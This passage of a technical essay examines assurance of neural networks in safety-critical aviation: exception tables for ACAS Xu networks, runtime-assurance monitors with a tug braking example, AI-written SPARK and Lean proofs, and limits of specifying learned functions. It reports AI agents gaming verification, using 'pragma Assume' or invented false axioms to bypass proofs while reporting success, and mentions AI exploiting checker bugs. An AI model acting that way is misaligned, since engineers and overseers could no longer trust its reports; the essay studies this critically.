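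5. In flight, the computer rounds the measurements to the nearest grid point and searches the stored exceptions. If the point is there, the computer issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network.

Suppose the table requires a sharp left turn at some grid point and the network gives a gentle one. Step 4 stores that point as an exception, so the system doesn't use the network's output there. The system is therefore right at every grid point, because each is either a stored exception or a point where step 3 found the network correct. A worse network makes the list of exceptions longer but doesn't introduce errors at these points.

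The comparison in step 3 has to use the same arithmetic as the aircraft, so engineers could repeat it with the deployed code. Checking all of VCAS would take about half an hour at the speed Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation.

| System | Grid points | Points the networks got right | Networks | Stored exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
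| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that the ACAS X table needs and the 512 MB of memory in a recent flight management computer. They also argue that Safety Nets satisfy EASA's objective on generalisation, because testing has covered every input the networks can receive.

### Whether the network saves anything

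The comparison with 4 GiB favors the Safety Nets, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than the real systems. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, but the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Each HCAS network handles 53,792 grid points. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the equivalent part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion, and they expect a production version to be considerably larger than theirs.

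A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the correct advisory at each point of the same grid. At one byte per point, the list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, in each case less than the Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that storing the exceptions more compactly would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to 20 MiB. But half a byte is enough to encode any of the nine advisories, which would reduce the plain VCAS list to about 17 MiB. The experiment shows that the method gives correct answers, but not that the networks save memory.

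Boniol and colleagues compressed the full horizontal ACAS Xu tables with binary decision diagrams instead of a network. These diagrams reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits of the input, and they store any repeated part of the series only once. Each 944 MB table shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and a check of every entry confirmed that the advisories had not changed. On four small embedded computers, a diagram took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for a network.

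Neither the diagrams nor Christensen and colleagues' networks include the scores behind each advisory, which ACAS Xu needs to avoid several aircraft at once. For a single intruder, the exact method is currently the better choice, and engineers can certify it as ordinary software.

### Between the grid points

The guarantee for HCAS and VCAS covers only the grid. In HCAS, directions are 9 degrees apart, and the distances include 25,000 and 30,000 feet with nothing in between. The computer treats an intruder at 27,000 feet as though it were at 25,000. The original systems interpolate between the scores of neighbouring points, so they may give different advice between grid points.

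Damour and colleagues had covered the space in between by dividing it into boxes with grid points at the corners. They used verifiers, including Reluplex, to find every advisory that a network could give in each box. If the table did not give all of those advisories for the box, they added it to the exceptions. The result holds for continuous measurements, but it is looser near a boundary between advisories. If the corners of a box call for different turns, the network is allowed to give any of those turns anywhere inside it. The slower verifiers also took two days or more, even though Damour and colleagues had limited the problem to 304,000 boxes by fixing both aircraft's speeds and considering only one value for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

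Both methods depend on a complete specification that existed before anyone trained a network. A sign reader has no comparable specification, and no table could list every image. Even for greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, the number of possible inputs has more than 24,000 digits.

A complete specification can still be questionable. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex rules against the tables and found that four fail on at least one table. Two of the four were originally meant for a single network, so their failure on other tables may not matter much. For the other two, someone has to decide whether the rule or the table is wrong.

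### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance needs a much smaller specification, because engineers only have to define which states are dangerous. It developed from the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller runs the system.

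*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards body ASTM, gives guidance on applying this idea to uncrewed aircraft. It calls the untrusted part the complex function and the backup the recovery function. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet whatever assurance level the safety assessment requires. The complex function can be a neural network, a commercial product with no development records, or a person. Replacing the complex function after certification takes relatively little new work.

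Adding a monitor and a backup may allow networks to be used in functions above level C. Suppose a network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail to correct one mistake in a million. The function then fails about once in a billion hours, which is the target for level A. Engineers could support the first figure with about 3,000 hours of testing, and the second with proofs and reliable hardware. But the second figure has to hold in the conditions where the network makes mistakes. If fog causes those mistakes and also prevents the monitor from detecting them, the real failure rate could be far higher.

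### A braking example

Suppose a network drives an airport tug towards a parked aircraft at 10 metres per second. A sensor measures the distance ahead, a monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds, and the backup controller applies the brakes. The monitor lets the network stay in control only while the measured distance is greater than

D = vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b) + e

The symbols have these meanings:

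- v is the tug's speed, here 10 m/s.
- t is the longest time from one check until full braking, if the next check calls for it. Here it is 0.5 seconds.
- a is the strongest acceleration the network can command, 1 m/s².
- b is the weakest deceleration that full braking can produce, 2 m/s².
- e is the most by which the sensor can overstate the distance, 1 metre.

The first two terms give the distance the tug covers before full braking, assuming that the network accelerates as hard as it can. The third gives the braking distance from the resulting speed of 10.5 m/s. Altogether,

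D = 5 + 0.125 + 27.56 + 1 ≈ 33.7 metres

If the measured distance is above this threshold, the network can keep control until the next check, and the backup can still stop the tug in time. Otherwise, the backup brakes immediately. As long as the tug starts far enough away, it cannot hit the aircraft, whatever the network does.

| Part | What engineers have to show | In the example |
|---|---|---|
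| Monitor | Its measurements are frequent and accurate enough | One check every 0.1 seconds, and no distance overstated by more than 1 metre |
| Switching rule | The backup can still prevent an accident if the network stays in control until the next check | The network keeps control only above distance D |
| Backup controller | It works from every state in which the monitor might call on it | Full braking within 0.4 seconds of a failed check, and at least 2 m/s² on every permitted surface |
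| Network | Nothing about its decisions | A separate limiter keeps acceleration to 1 m/s² |

Because the monitor is ordinary software, engineers could write it in SPARK, prove that it calculates D without a runtime error, and use response-time analysis to show that every check finishes on time. The brakes need physical evidence, because if ice reduced the deceleration to 1.5 m/s², the tug could hit the aircraft at about 5 m/s even if every line of code were correct. ASTM therefore requires designers to work out where both the monitor and the backup are effective, and to use the system only there.

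A cautious backup also restricts the network. With brakes twice as strong, D would fall to about 20 metres, and the network could drive much closer before the backup took over. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this with a mobile robot that switches among several backup controllers as conditions change. The robot stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults, and also when its main controller had been trained to imitate examples.

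Engineers must also decide when to return control to the network. If the network took over again at 33.8 metres, it might have to hand control back a moment later, so ASTM advises designers to prevent frequent switching. An aircraft in the air cannot stop, so its backup needs a manoeuvre that it can continue safely, such as a level turn. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) notes that when several controllers operate independently, engineers have to consider how the controllers interact as well as whether each is safe. For example, two aircraft might turn into each other even though each turn seemed sensible on its own.

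### When perception is the learned part

The tug's monitor needs the distance to the parked aircraft. If that distance comes from a network that finds obstacles in camera images, and the network misses the aircraft, the monitor will detect no problem and the tug will drive on. This is the main objection to runtime assurance, which protects against bad decisions. Many engineers want to use machine learning for perception, and a monitor that relies on the same perception will have the same errors.

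Because of this problem, ASTM's standard allows the monitor and backup to use only assured data. An input manager can check less trustworthy data before passing it on, for example by comparing several sensors or rejecting values that change impossibly fast. For a sign reader, it could compare each reading with the aircraft's satellite position and a map of the airport. This would catch many misreadings, but not those of a temporary sign missing from the map. Checks on individual values also cannot reveal an obstacle that no sensor has reported.

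One reply is that many dangerous states can be recognised without learned perception. The US Air Force's F-16s have an automatic system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The system needs the aircraft's position and motion and the height of the terrain, all of which can be obtained without a neural network. ASTM uses such systems as an example of runtime assurance, with the pilot as the complex function.

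Further evidence comes from a 2024 test on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system called Guardrails in five flights. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level turn of 180 degrees, and finds the smallest margin, h, between the predicted path and any limit. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

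command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β determines how early the system intervenes. If β were 0.01 per foot, a margin of 100 feet would make λ about 0.37, and the backup would contribute about 37 percent of the command. At zero margin, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

The pilot tried to break through an altitude floor and ceiling, cross a virtual fence and exceed a limit of 4 g. In all 14 tests, the aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the fence. It exceeded the acceleration limits by fractions of a g because its controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. It also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the backup.

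These results show that the method can work on a fast aircraft under deliberate provocation, but fourteen tests are too few to establish much about rare failures. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Singletary also runs a company that develops such systems. Guardrails can supervise a neural network, but it supervised a person in these flights.

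Researchers have also tested the combination with learned controllers. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related system that supervised a neural network flying a simulated VISTA. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used drones in place of spacecraft, with runtime assurance limiting the position and speed that a neural controller could command. In both cases, the learned component controlled movement, so the tests do not answer the objection about perception.

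Another reply is to apply the Simplex idea to perception itself. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) does this for autonomous vehicles and lets the learned and safety components cooperate more closely than earlier designs did. The backup can be simpler than the network because it doesn't have to identify what is in the tug's path. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can detect a solid object there, and a short program can compare the distance to it with D.

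This approach works best at low speeds. At 30 m/s, the tug would need a clear path of about 249 metres, and a simple detector might not reliably find a small obstacle that far away. The approach also helps only when the danger has a simple physical description. A lidar could stop a tug before it hit a runway sign, but it could not check whether the network had read the sign correctly.

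## Using AI to write verified programs instead of deploying a learned function

Runtime assurance keeps the neural network on board and limits what it can do. Engineers could instead use AI only during design. An AI system would write an ordinary program in a language such as SPARK and a proof that the program meets its specification. A separate tool would check the proof, and the aircraft would carry only the program. Boniol and colleagues' decision diagrams similarly replaced the neural network in collision avoidance, although a conventional algorithm produced them.

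This approach avoids the problem of tracing a learned function's weights to requirements. The specification comes before the program, a reviewer can trace each part of the code to a requirement, and the existing rules for airborne software apply. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written code, describes the full task as producing an implementation, a specification and a proof. People should write or at least approve the specification, because an AI system that writes its own can choose one that is easy to prove.

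### Why nobody has to trust the AI

Cramer and McIntyre (2025), in *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK*, give a small SPARK program that doubles a number by starting from zero and adding 2 on each pass through a loop. To prove that it works, GNATprove needs a loop invariant. Suppose an AI system proposes

Result = 3 × Count

where Count is the number of completed passes. This is true at the start, when both are zero. After one pass, Result is 2 and the right-hand side is 3, so the proof fails. If the AI system proposes Result = 2 × Count, the proof succeeds. The system's reasons for choosing an invariant make no difference, and a bad suggestion only wastes time.

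Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because the proof checker will reject any nonsense they produce and they will have to try again. Kleppmann adds that the checker is a small program, so it is very hard to get a false proof past it.

That description fits the proof assistants Lean and Rocq, in which a small core, called the kernel, checks every proof step. SPARK users have to trust much more software, including GNATprove's translation and the automatic provers.

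DO-178C already makes a similar distinction between tools. A company has to qualify any tool whose output it relies on without verifying. It would therefore have to qualify the proof checker, but not an AI system whose code and proofs it checked by other means.

### What people still have to trust

The specification is the weakest point. Suppose an AI system has to write a function that chooses a speed for the airport tug, in whole metres per second, given the distance to an obstacle. With brakes that slow the tug by 2 m/s², it needs v²/4 metres to stop from speed v. The engineers write this contract:

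```
function Safe_Speed (Distance : Metres) return Speed
  with Post => Safe_Speed'Result ** 2 <= 4 * Distance;
```

The AI system returns this program:

```
function Safe_Speed (Distance : Metres) return Speed is
begin
   return 0;
end Safe_Speed;
```

The proof succeeds, since zero is never more than 4 × Distance, but the tug never moves. The engineers also wanted the highest safe speed, so they can add a rule that the result must either be the top speed or be high enough that another 1 m/s would break the first rule. For an obstacle 25 metres away and a top speed of at least 10 m/s, the only permitted answer is now 10 m/s.

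Real specifications have subtler gaps. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote and proved security software in SPARK, including code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections. SSH derives its encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order, and an agent swapped two of them. GNATprove still proved every condition, because the proof covered runtime errors and no contract specified the order. When Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the opening exchange succeeded but the first encrypted packet failed. A test between two copies of the same program would probably have passed, because both would have made the same mistake.

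Engineers must also trust the checker and the axioms it accepts. SPARK's `pragma Assume` tells GNATprove to take a statement as true. One of Philipp's agents used it to bypass conditions it could not prove, and then reported success. A written rule stopped this, but the agent later excluded pieces of code from the analysis instead.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. An early version of the system, CryptoProver, reported that it had proved 97.1 percent of the conditions in a cryptographic library. An audit found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of which were false for some inputs. Another five proofs had broken other parts of the library.

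The agent had instructions not to do either. A program enforced only one rule, the ban on changing the specification, and that rule held through all 451 rounds of work. Sun and colleagues therefore added automatic checks for new axioms, broken modules and proofs copied from the library's history. These rules now work much like a Ravenscar profile for the AI system's output, in that a tool rejects whatever they forbid.

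SPARK proofs also depend on the compiler, but engineers can avoid this by proving properties of the compiled machine code. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that one definition of a processor's instructions can then cover programs from many languages and compilers. The proofs become much longer, but that matters less when people don't have to write or read them.

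Finally, every proof makes assumptions about the environment. The contract for the tug, for example, assumes that ice has not weakened the brakes.

### From annotations to whole libraries

In early 2025, language models could do part of this work on small programs. Cramer and McIntyre took 16 SPARK programs and removed some of the annotations needed for the proofs. Their tool prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to restore loop invariants and assertions without changing the code, ran GNATprove, and could send the error messages back to the model for another attempt. The tool solved 50.7 percent of the resulting cases.

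Writing both the program and the proof from a formal specification is harder. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications in three languages.

| Language | Specifications | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass conditions to automatic provers, as SPARK does, while a Lean user has to direct the proof more closely, which may explain some of the difference. Adding a description in ordinary English made no significant difference, so the formal specification apparently gave the models enough information. On the narrower task of verifying programs in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

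By mid-2026, agents were working on much larger programs. Philipp's collection, which includes encryption algorithms, a messaging client and several internet protocols, has 77,700 lines and 49,280 verification conditions. A person wrote the component that accounts for 5,039 of those conditions. Philipp first used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and then Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and noticed no change in quality, as one would expect if quality depends mostly on the prover.

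Most of the modules reached only SPARK's Silver level, which means they were proved free of runtime errors. GNATprove proved full functional correctness for a few algorithms with simple mathematics, such as the AES cipher, and for code that parses security certificates. No protocol had a proof that it was secure or followed its standard.

The time savings were large but hard to measure. One encryption scheme took about six hours of human supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer on a comparable version. That is a ratio of 40 to 1, or about 20 to 1 after including review and preparing the agent's instructions. Philipp calls this single comparison only illustrative.

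The later version of CryptoProver proved the whole cryptographic library, which the messaging app Signal uses, in 11.4 hours for $466.99. The original developers reported that their work took three people five months. But CryptoProver started with the contracts for the library's public functions and a collection of trusted mathematical facts, so the two figures do not cover the same work.

In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents proved 22 theorems about code that decompresses files. One function, lzma_decode, took 1,595 sessions. People controlled the specifications throughout.

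*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) went furthest towards proving the properties that users care about. The team at Google DeepMind verified the machine code of Signal's own protocol library without modifying it. People guided one agent as it wrote the specifications, and other agents then produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The verified properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor definitions, which is far less than the proof itself but still a lot for people to review.

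### The 123-library project

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the broadest project so far, in which Anthropic and the verification company Theorem worked on 123 open-source libraries. They used each library's existing fuzz tests so that they didn't have to write a new specification for it. A fuzz test calls the library with huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any cause a crash.

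Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the process:

1. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz test into one program, and adds checks that make memory errors cause a crash.
2. A tool turns the test into a theorem that the program never crashes on any input under 64 megabytes.
3. Anthropic's model Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the tool generates a new theorem for the patched program.

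A patch could make a theorem easy to prove by removing useful behaviour, so the system penalises patches and keeps a record for people to audit. The project proved theorems for 239 tests and found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project took a few weeks.

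The theorems have clear limits:

| Aspect | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Use of the library | The calls that the fuzz test makes | Other functions, or the same functions in another order |
| Property | The program exits normally, with no memory error or failed assertion | Correct results, unless the test checks them |
| Platform | Single-threaded programs on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor | Several threads, other processors |
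| Version | The compiled program, including any patches | Copies without the patches |

Anthropic acknowledges, as Leip notes, that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Leip's team has started on x86, which has a much more complicated instruction set. The team's first published proof covers complete runs of one program but assumes a specific processor model.

The more serious limit is that a proof covers only the ways its test uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented library that reads data in pieces. Its fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it, and a proof shows that this sequence never crashes. But the library checks each request against the total length instead of the amount left. If a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte source and then asks for 40 more, the library copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. The proof is correct, but it doesn't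 cover a second read.

They suggest replacing fuzz tests with test programs that can make every permitted sequence of calls, and have published such programs for 29 libraries. Proofs about these programs would be harder, because a sequence can have any length and each call can change what the next one does.

Claude also produced some proofs of correct results. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions one showing that the Linux kernel's decompression code follows its published standard. That proof was possible because the standard already existed. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as proofs get easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. They work for a verification company that would benefit from demand for such expertise, but the projects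 above support their claim.

### Proposals for provably safe AI

*Provably Safe Systems*, a 2023 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, applies the same idea to AI in general. It argues that people should control powerful AI through mathematical proof. A neural network could learn a task, and other tools could then turn what it learned into an ordinary program and prove that program safe. Computers could refuse to run code that lacked the required proof.

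The best argument for having an AI system write verified programs is that the approach does not depend on the system's intentions. A more capable system might deceive a human reviewer more easily, but it cannot prove a false theorem in a sound logic. It can also help write proofs that people would find too long or difficult. The projects of 2026 support this last point, since the cost of proofs has fallen sharply as models have improved. A capable system might still exploit a bug in the checker. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that researchers now consider this possibility when they discuss new proofs in Lean.

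*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader family of approaches. Each has a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the tug, the world model would describe the brakes, the sensor and the ground, and the specification might limit the probability of a collision.

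*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of that proposal, responds to two main critiques. One is an essay by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and the other is *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk that Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave. Dickson objects that a proof applies to a model of the physical world, which may be wrong, and that supporters believe they can guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that Dalrymple and colleagues allow the specification to include probabilities. That answers the second objection, but the calculated probability still depends on the model. If the model leaves out ice, for example, the estimated risk of a collision will be too low.

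Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that follow logically from the chosen axioms. Some supporters take it to mean that any safety property a system really has must have a proof, but many such properties depend on facts about the physical world. For example, no one can prove that a tug can stop on ice without first adding facts about ice to the axioms, and the theorem doesn't help find those facts.

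The objection is harder to answer when the environment includes people. Proving that an AI system would not manipulate its users would require a sound model of human psychology that included every way a person might react. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could produce such a model. The commenter suspected that in practice the proposal meant either not building such systems or restricting them to tasks whose results people could formally verify, and asked how much economically valuable work would remain.

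Another critic called the claim that useful guarantees are feasible "risible", and argued that nobody who had a real guarantee would need to monitor the system as it ran. The second point is too strong, because a proof that the tug can stop assumes a certain braking strength, and a monitor can detect when the brakes are weaker than that. In reply, another commenter thought that much of the programme was unrealistic in the near term but that using AI to improve software security was worth keeping. AI-assisted verification has since advanced quickly in that area.

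### Where the approach fits

The method works best when people can define the right answer without using a trained network. It suits file parsers and protocols because file formats have published definitions and protocols have written standards. Philipp proposes that standards bodies also publish specifications that a prover can read. If the SSH standard had come in that form, the swapped items would have made the proof fail.

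Control software is also a good candidate, because engineers can often specify its limits, modes and permitted responses, and SPARK has long been used to write it. But the AI projects described here mostly concern cryptography, parsing and communications, so they provide little direct evidence about flight controls. Thales's difficulties with numerical code suggest that floating-point calculations could be harder for AI systems too.

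Keles argues that correctness gets harder to define as software gets closer to its users. The rules for a database are fairly clear, but whether a screen layout is correct depends partly on taste. Perception and language tasks are harder still, because nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that does them as well as a trained network.

An AI system could write and prove the sign reader's code for cropping the image, running the network and comparing the result with an airport map. It could also write the whole sign reader in SPARK by copying a trained network's weights into a table, but that program would contain the same learned function and misread the same signs.

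## Whether a learned function can have a specification

Copying a trained network into SPARK code does not help anyone prove that it reads signs correctly, because the proof would need a definition of a correct reading. The main objection to a SPARK for machine learning generalises this example:

1. Engineers can prove a program correct only against a specification that is independent of the program.
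2. Developers use machine learning for tasks that nobody can specify.
3. Restricting a model, its file format or its architecture does not supply a specification, so restriction cannot make learned functions provably correct.

A proof of correctness needs an independent specification. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), formal verification depends on a precise mathematical statement of what a system is supposed to do. A network's weights can serve as the specification for inference code, but they describe what the network does, not what it should do. If engineers used them as the specification for reading signs, every misreading would count as correct.

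Labelled data come closer to being a specification. A person looked at each photograph and wrote down what was on the sign, so the labels are independent of the network. But they specify the answer only for the photographs in the set. Suppose a function has four true-or-false inputs and a true-or-false output. The inputs have 16 possible combinations. Labels for ten of these leave six open, so 2⁶ = 64 different functions fit the labels. For images, the labels cover almost none of the possible inputs.

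*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) rejects training data as a substitute for a specification, both for this reason and because nothing guarantees that the data are representative. It would instead require developers to write the strongest partial specification they can, along with requirements for the data. Published research often lacks even the data requirements. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a dataset for automatic landing, notes that earlier studies rarely describe the design of their datasets or the operational design domain in detail.

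### Tasks that people can specify

Salay and Czarnecki would allow machine learning only where an ordinary program could not acceptably meet the requirement. Nobody can fully specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but engineers can specify "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" and meet it with an ordinary program much like the lidar check on the airport tug. Detecting obstacles is enough if the car only has to stop, but a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles must also identify which is a person.

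Developers use learning for most perception and language tasks because nobody can write a specification for them, but they also use it for tasks they can specify. The ACAS Xu networks had a complete table to imitate, and Collins Aerospace's altitude network replaced an algorithm that was correct but slow. Some requirements are also easy to state but hard to meet with a hand-written program. An engineer can say in one line that a drone must stay within certain limits and still prefer to train the controller.

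When people say that a task has no specification, they may mean any of three things:

- There is no right answer, even in principle.
- There is a right answer for every input, but no compact statement of it.
- Someone can state the requirement, but no program can check whether an output meets it.

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) distinguishes having no specification from having one that nobody has written down. Most ordinary software has only informal specifications or none, but its developers could in principle write one. For example, a tax return is correct or wrong even if nobody has written out the rules for the program. The paper argues that machine-learning models lack even an unwritten specification.

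There is a right answer for each legible photograph of an airport sign, because the airport knows what the sign says. Identifying pedestrians is less clear-cut, since people might disagree about whether someone climbing off a bicycle counts as one, but developers could settle many such cases by convention.

A specification can be very large, since a computer could check a learned function against every entry in the ACAS Xu tables. People need something shorter to judge whether the tables themselves are right, and they can review the encounter model and penalties used to generate them.

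The main difficulty in perception is checking whether the output meets the requirement. "The output must match the text on the sign" is short and clear, but a program that has only the pixels cannot check it without reading the sign. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about pedestrians, since a program that could reliably find every pedestrian in an image would already have solved the problem.

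A requirement written in formal logic can still rely on terms that nobody can fully specify. Salay and Czarnecki define a typical pedestrian as an object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, suitably connected. The formula is exact, but a program still has to recognise an arm in an array of pixels, and there is no complete specification of an arm. They call this the grounding problem.

### How many functions have a short description

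A counting argument seems to rule out compact specifications. A function with n true-or-false inputs has 2ⁿ possible combinations of input values and two possible answers for each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions.

| Inputs (n) | Length of the full table of answers | Number of functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 bits | 16 |
| 4 | 16 bits | 65,536 |
| 10 | 1,024 bits | About 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 80,000 (a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels) | 2^80,000 bits | 2^(2^80,000) |

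Every description is a string of bits, and only 2ᵏ − 1 strings are shorter than k bits, so fewer than one function in 1,000 can have a description more than 10 bits shorter than its full table. For functions of images, that table is far too long for any computer to store, so almost none of these functions can be written down.

But almost all of these functions are useless. They assign answers without any pattern, so two nearly identical photographs of a sign are as likely to get different answers as the same answer. Counting functions does not show that the few functions people want lack short descriptions. Some functions of 80,000 inputs are easy to describe, such as "true if an odd number of the inputs are true".

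Successful training is evidence that many useful functions can be described fairly briefly, at least approximately. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 4 megabytes to store, not counting its architecture. If it classifies 99 percent of test signs correctly, those 4 megabytes describe a function that agrees with the desired one on 99 percent of such signs.

This does not give engineers a specification. The remaining 1 percent might take much longer to describe, and no reviewer can compare a million weights with what the airport wants. A shorter description in terms people understand may exist, but no algorithm can always find the shortest one. Counting therefore doesn't settle whether a learned function can have a specification.

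### A table, a runway and a language model

How much of a specification engineers can write depends heavily on the task.

| Task | Does each input have a right answer? | Where can engineers find it? | Can a program check an output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a collision-avoidance table | Yes, at every grid point | In the table | Yes |
| Detecting a runway in an image | Yes, if the runway is visible | In the geometry of the runway and camera | Yes, if it knows where the aircraft was |
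| Answering any request in ordinary language | Often several acceptable answers, or a disputed one | Partly in rules and reference works | Only for some tasks, such as writing code with a specification |

Runways are easier to specify than pedestrians because they have a known shape and position. If a camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres ahead should appear 2,000 × 45/3,000 = 30 pixels wide. Engineers who know the aircraft's position and orientation can calculate where each corner of the runway should appear in the image and compare the network's answer with the calculation.

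*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) shows how much of the task engineers can write down. Its case study defines a realistic landing approach by six parameters, with a permitted range for each. It also assumes that the runway has distinctive markings and is fully visible, that only one runway fits the approach, and that the aircraft lands in clear daylight without fog. The researchers put all the images of each runway into the same part of the dataset, because otherwise almost identical images could appear in both training and validation and make the network seem to generalise better than it does.

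This defines the correct answer for each permitted position, but not which images a camera could record from there. Shadows, tyre marks and wet tarmac alter the pixels without changing the runway's position.

A general-purpose language model is much harder to specify. A developer can write that the model should be honest and refuse harmful requests, but "honest" and "harmful" are as hard to define in terms of text as "arm" is in terms of pixels. People also disagree about which requests are harmful, so part of the task may have no single right answer.

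### Where the comparison with SPARK breaks down

SPARK users can prove the absence of runtime errors with little extra work, because the definition of Ada supplies the checks. An index beyond the end of an array is an error in any program, whether it controls a flight or runs a payroll, so the tool can check for it without a description of the program's purpose. These checks also catch some logic errors. For example, miscounting the passes through a loop often makes a program read past the end of an array, and the failed proof exposes the mistake.

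The same checks can find faults in machine-learning software. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) reports that researchers ran a traditional static-analysis tool on YOLO, a widely used program for detecting objects in images, and found several kinds of runtime error. These faults are in the code, not in what the network has learned.

Suppose engineers replaced all the weights of a sign-reading network with random numbers in the same range. The new network would perform the same multiplications and read the same places in memory, and a proof that bounded the arithmetic by the range of the weights would still hold. The network's readings would be worthless, but misreading a sign breaks none of Ada's rules, so the proof can't be used to distinguish a good network from a random one.

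*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) traces the difference to the design of a machine-learning system, which determines how the system learns but not what it will learn. Salay and Czarnecki reached a similar conclusion about ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, which lists the use of language subsets among the topics for coding guidelines. They judged such subsets not directly relevant to models because the subsets are meant to guide programmers writing in the language, and programmers don't write a network's weights.

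Supporters of restriction can point out that SPARK users seldom specify everything a program should do either. Most critical SPARK code has a Silver-level proof, which lets a certifier conclude that certain errors cannot occur, while tests and reviews check that the code functions correctly. A partial proof about a network could likewise rule out certain errors, with tests and reviews used to check the rest of its behavior.

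But those tests and reviews also depend on specifications, even if informal ones. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the methods recommended by ISO 26262 would remain usable without a specification, giving double weight to those the standard highly recommends.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can understand the implementation | 50% | 52% |
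| A specification, but people cannot understand the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A network that recognises pedestrians has neither a full specification nor an implementation that people can easily follow, so either row alone understates the difficulty. The percentages are only a rough guide because they count recommended methods, not the faults each would find.

Records of failures in service could show how useful partial proofs would be for networks. If most dangerous failures of learned components broke a rule that engineers could have stated in advance, the proofs would be about as useful as Silver-level proofs are for ordinary code. They would be much less useful if most of these failures were misreadings that broke no such rule.

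### Requirements that do not mention the right answer

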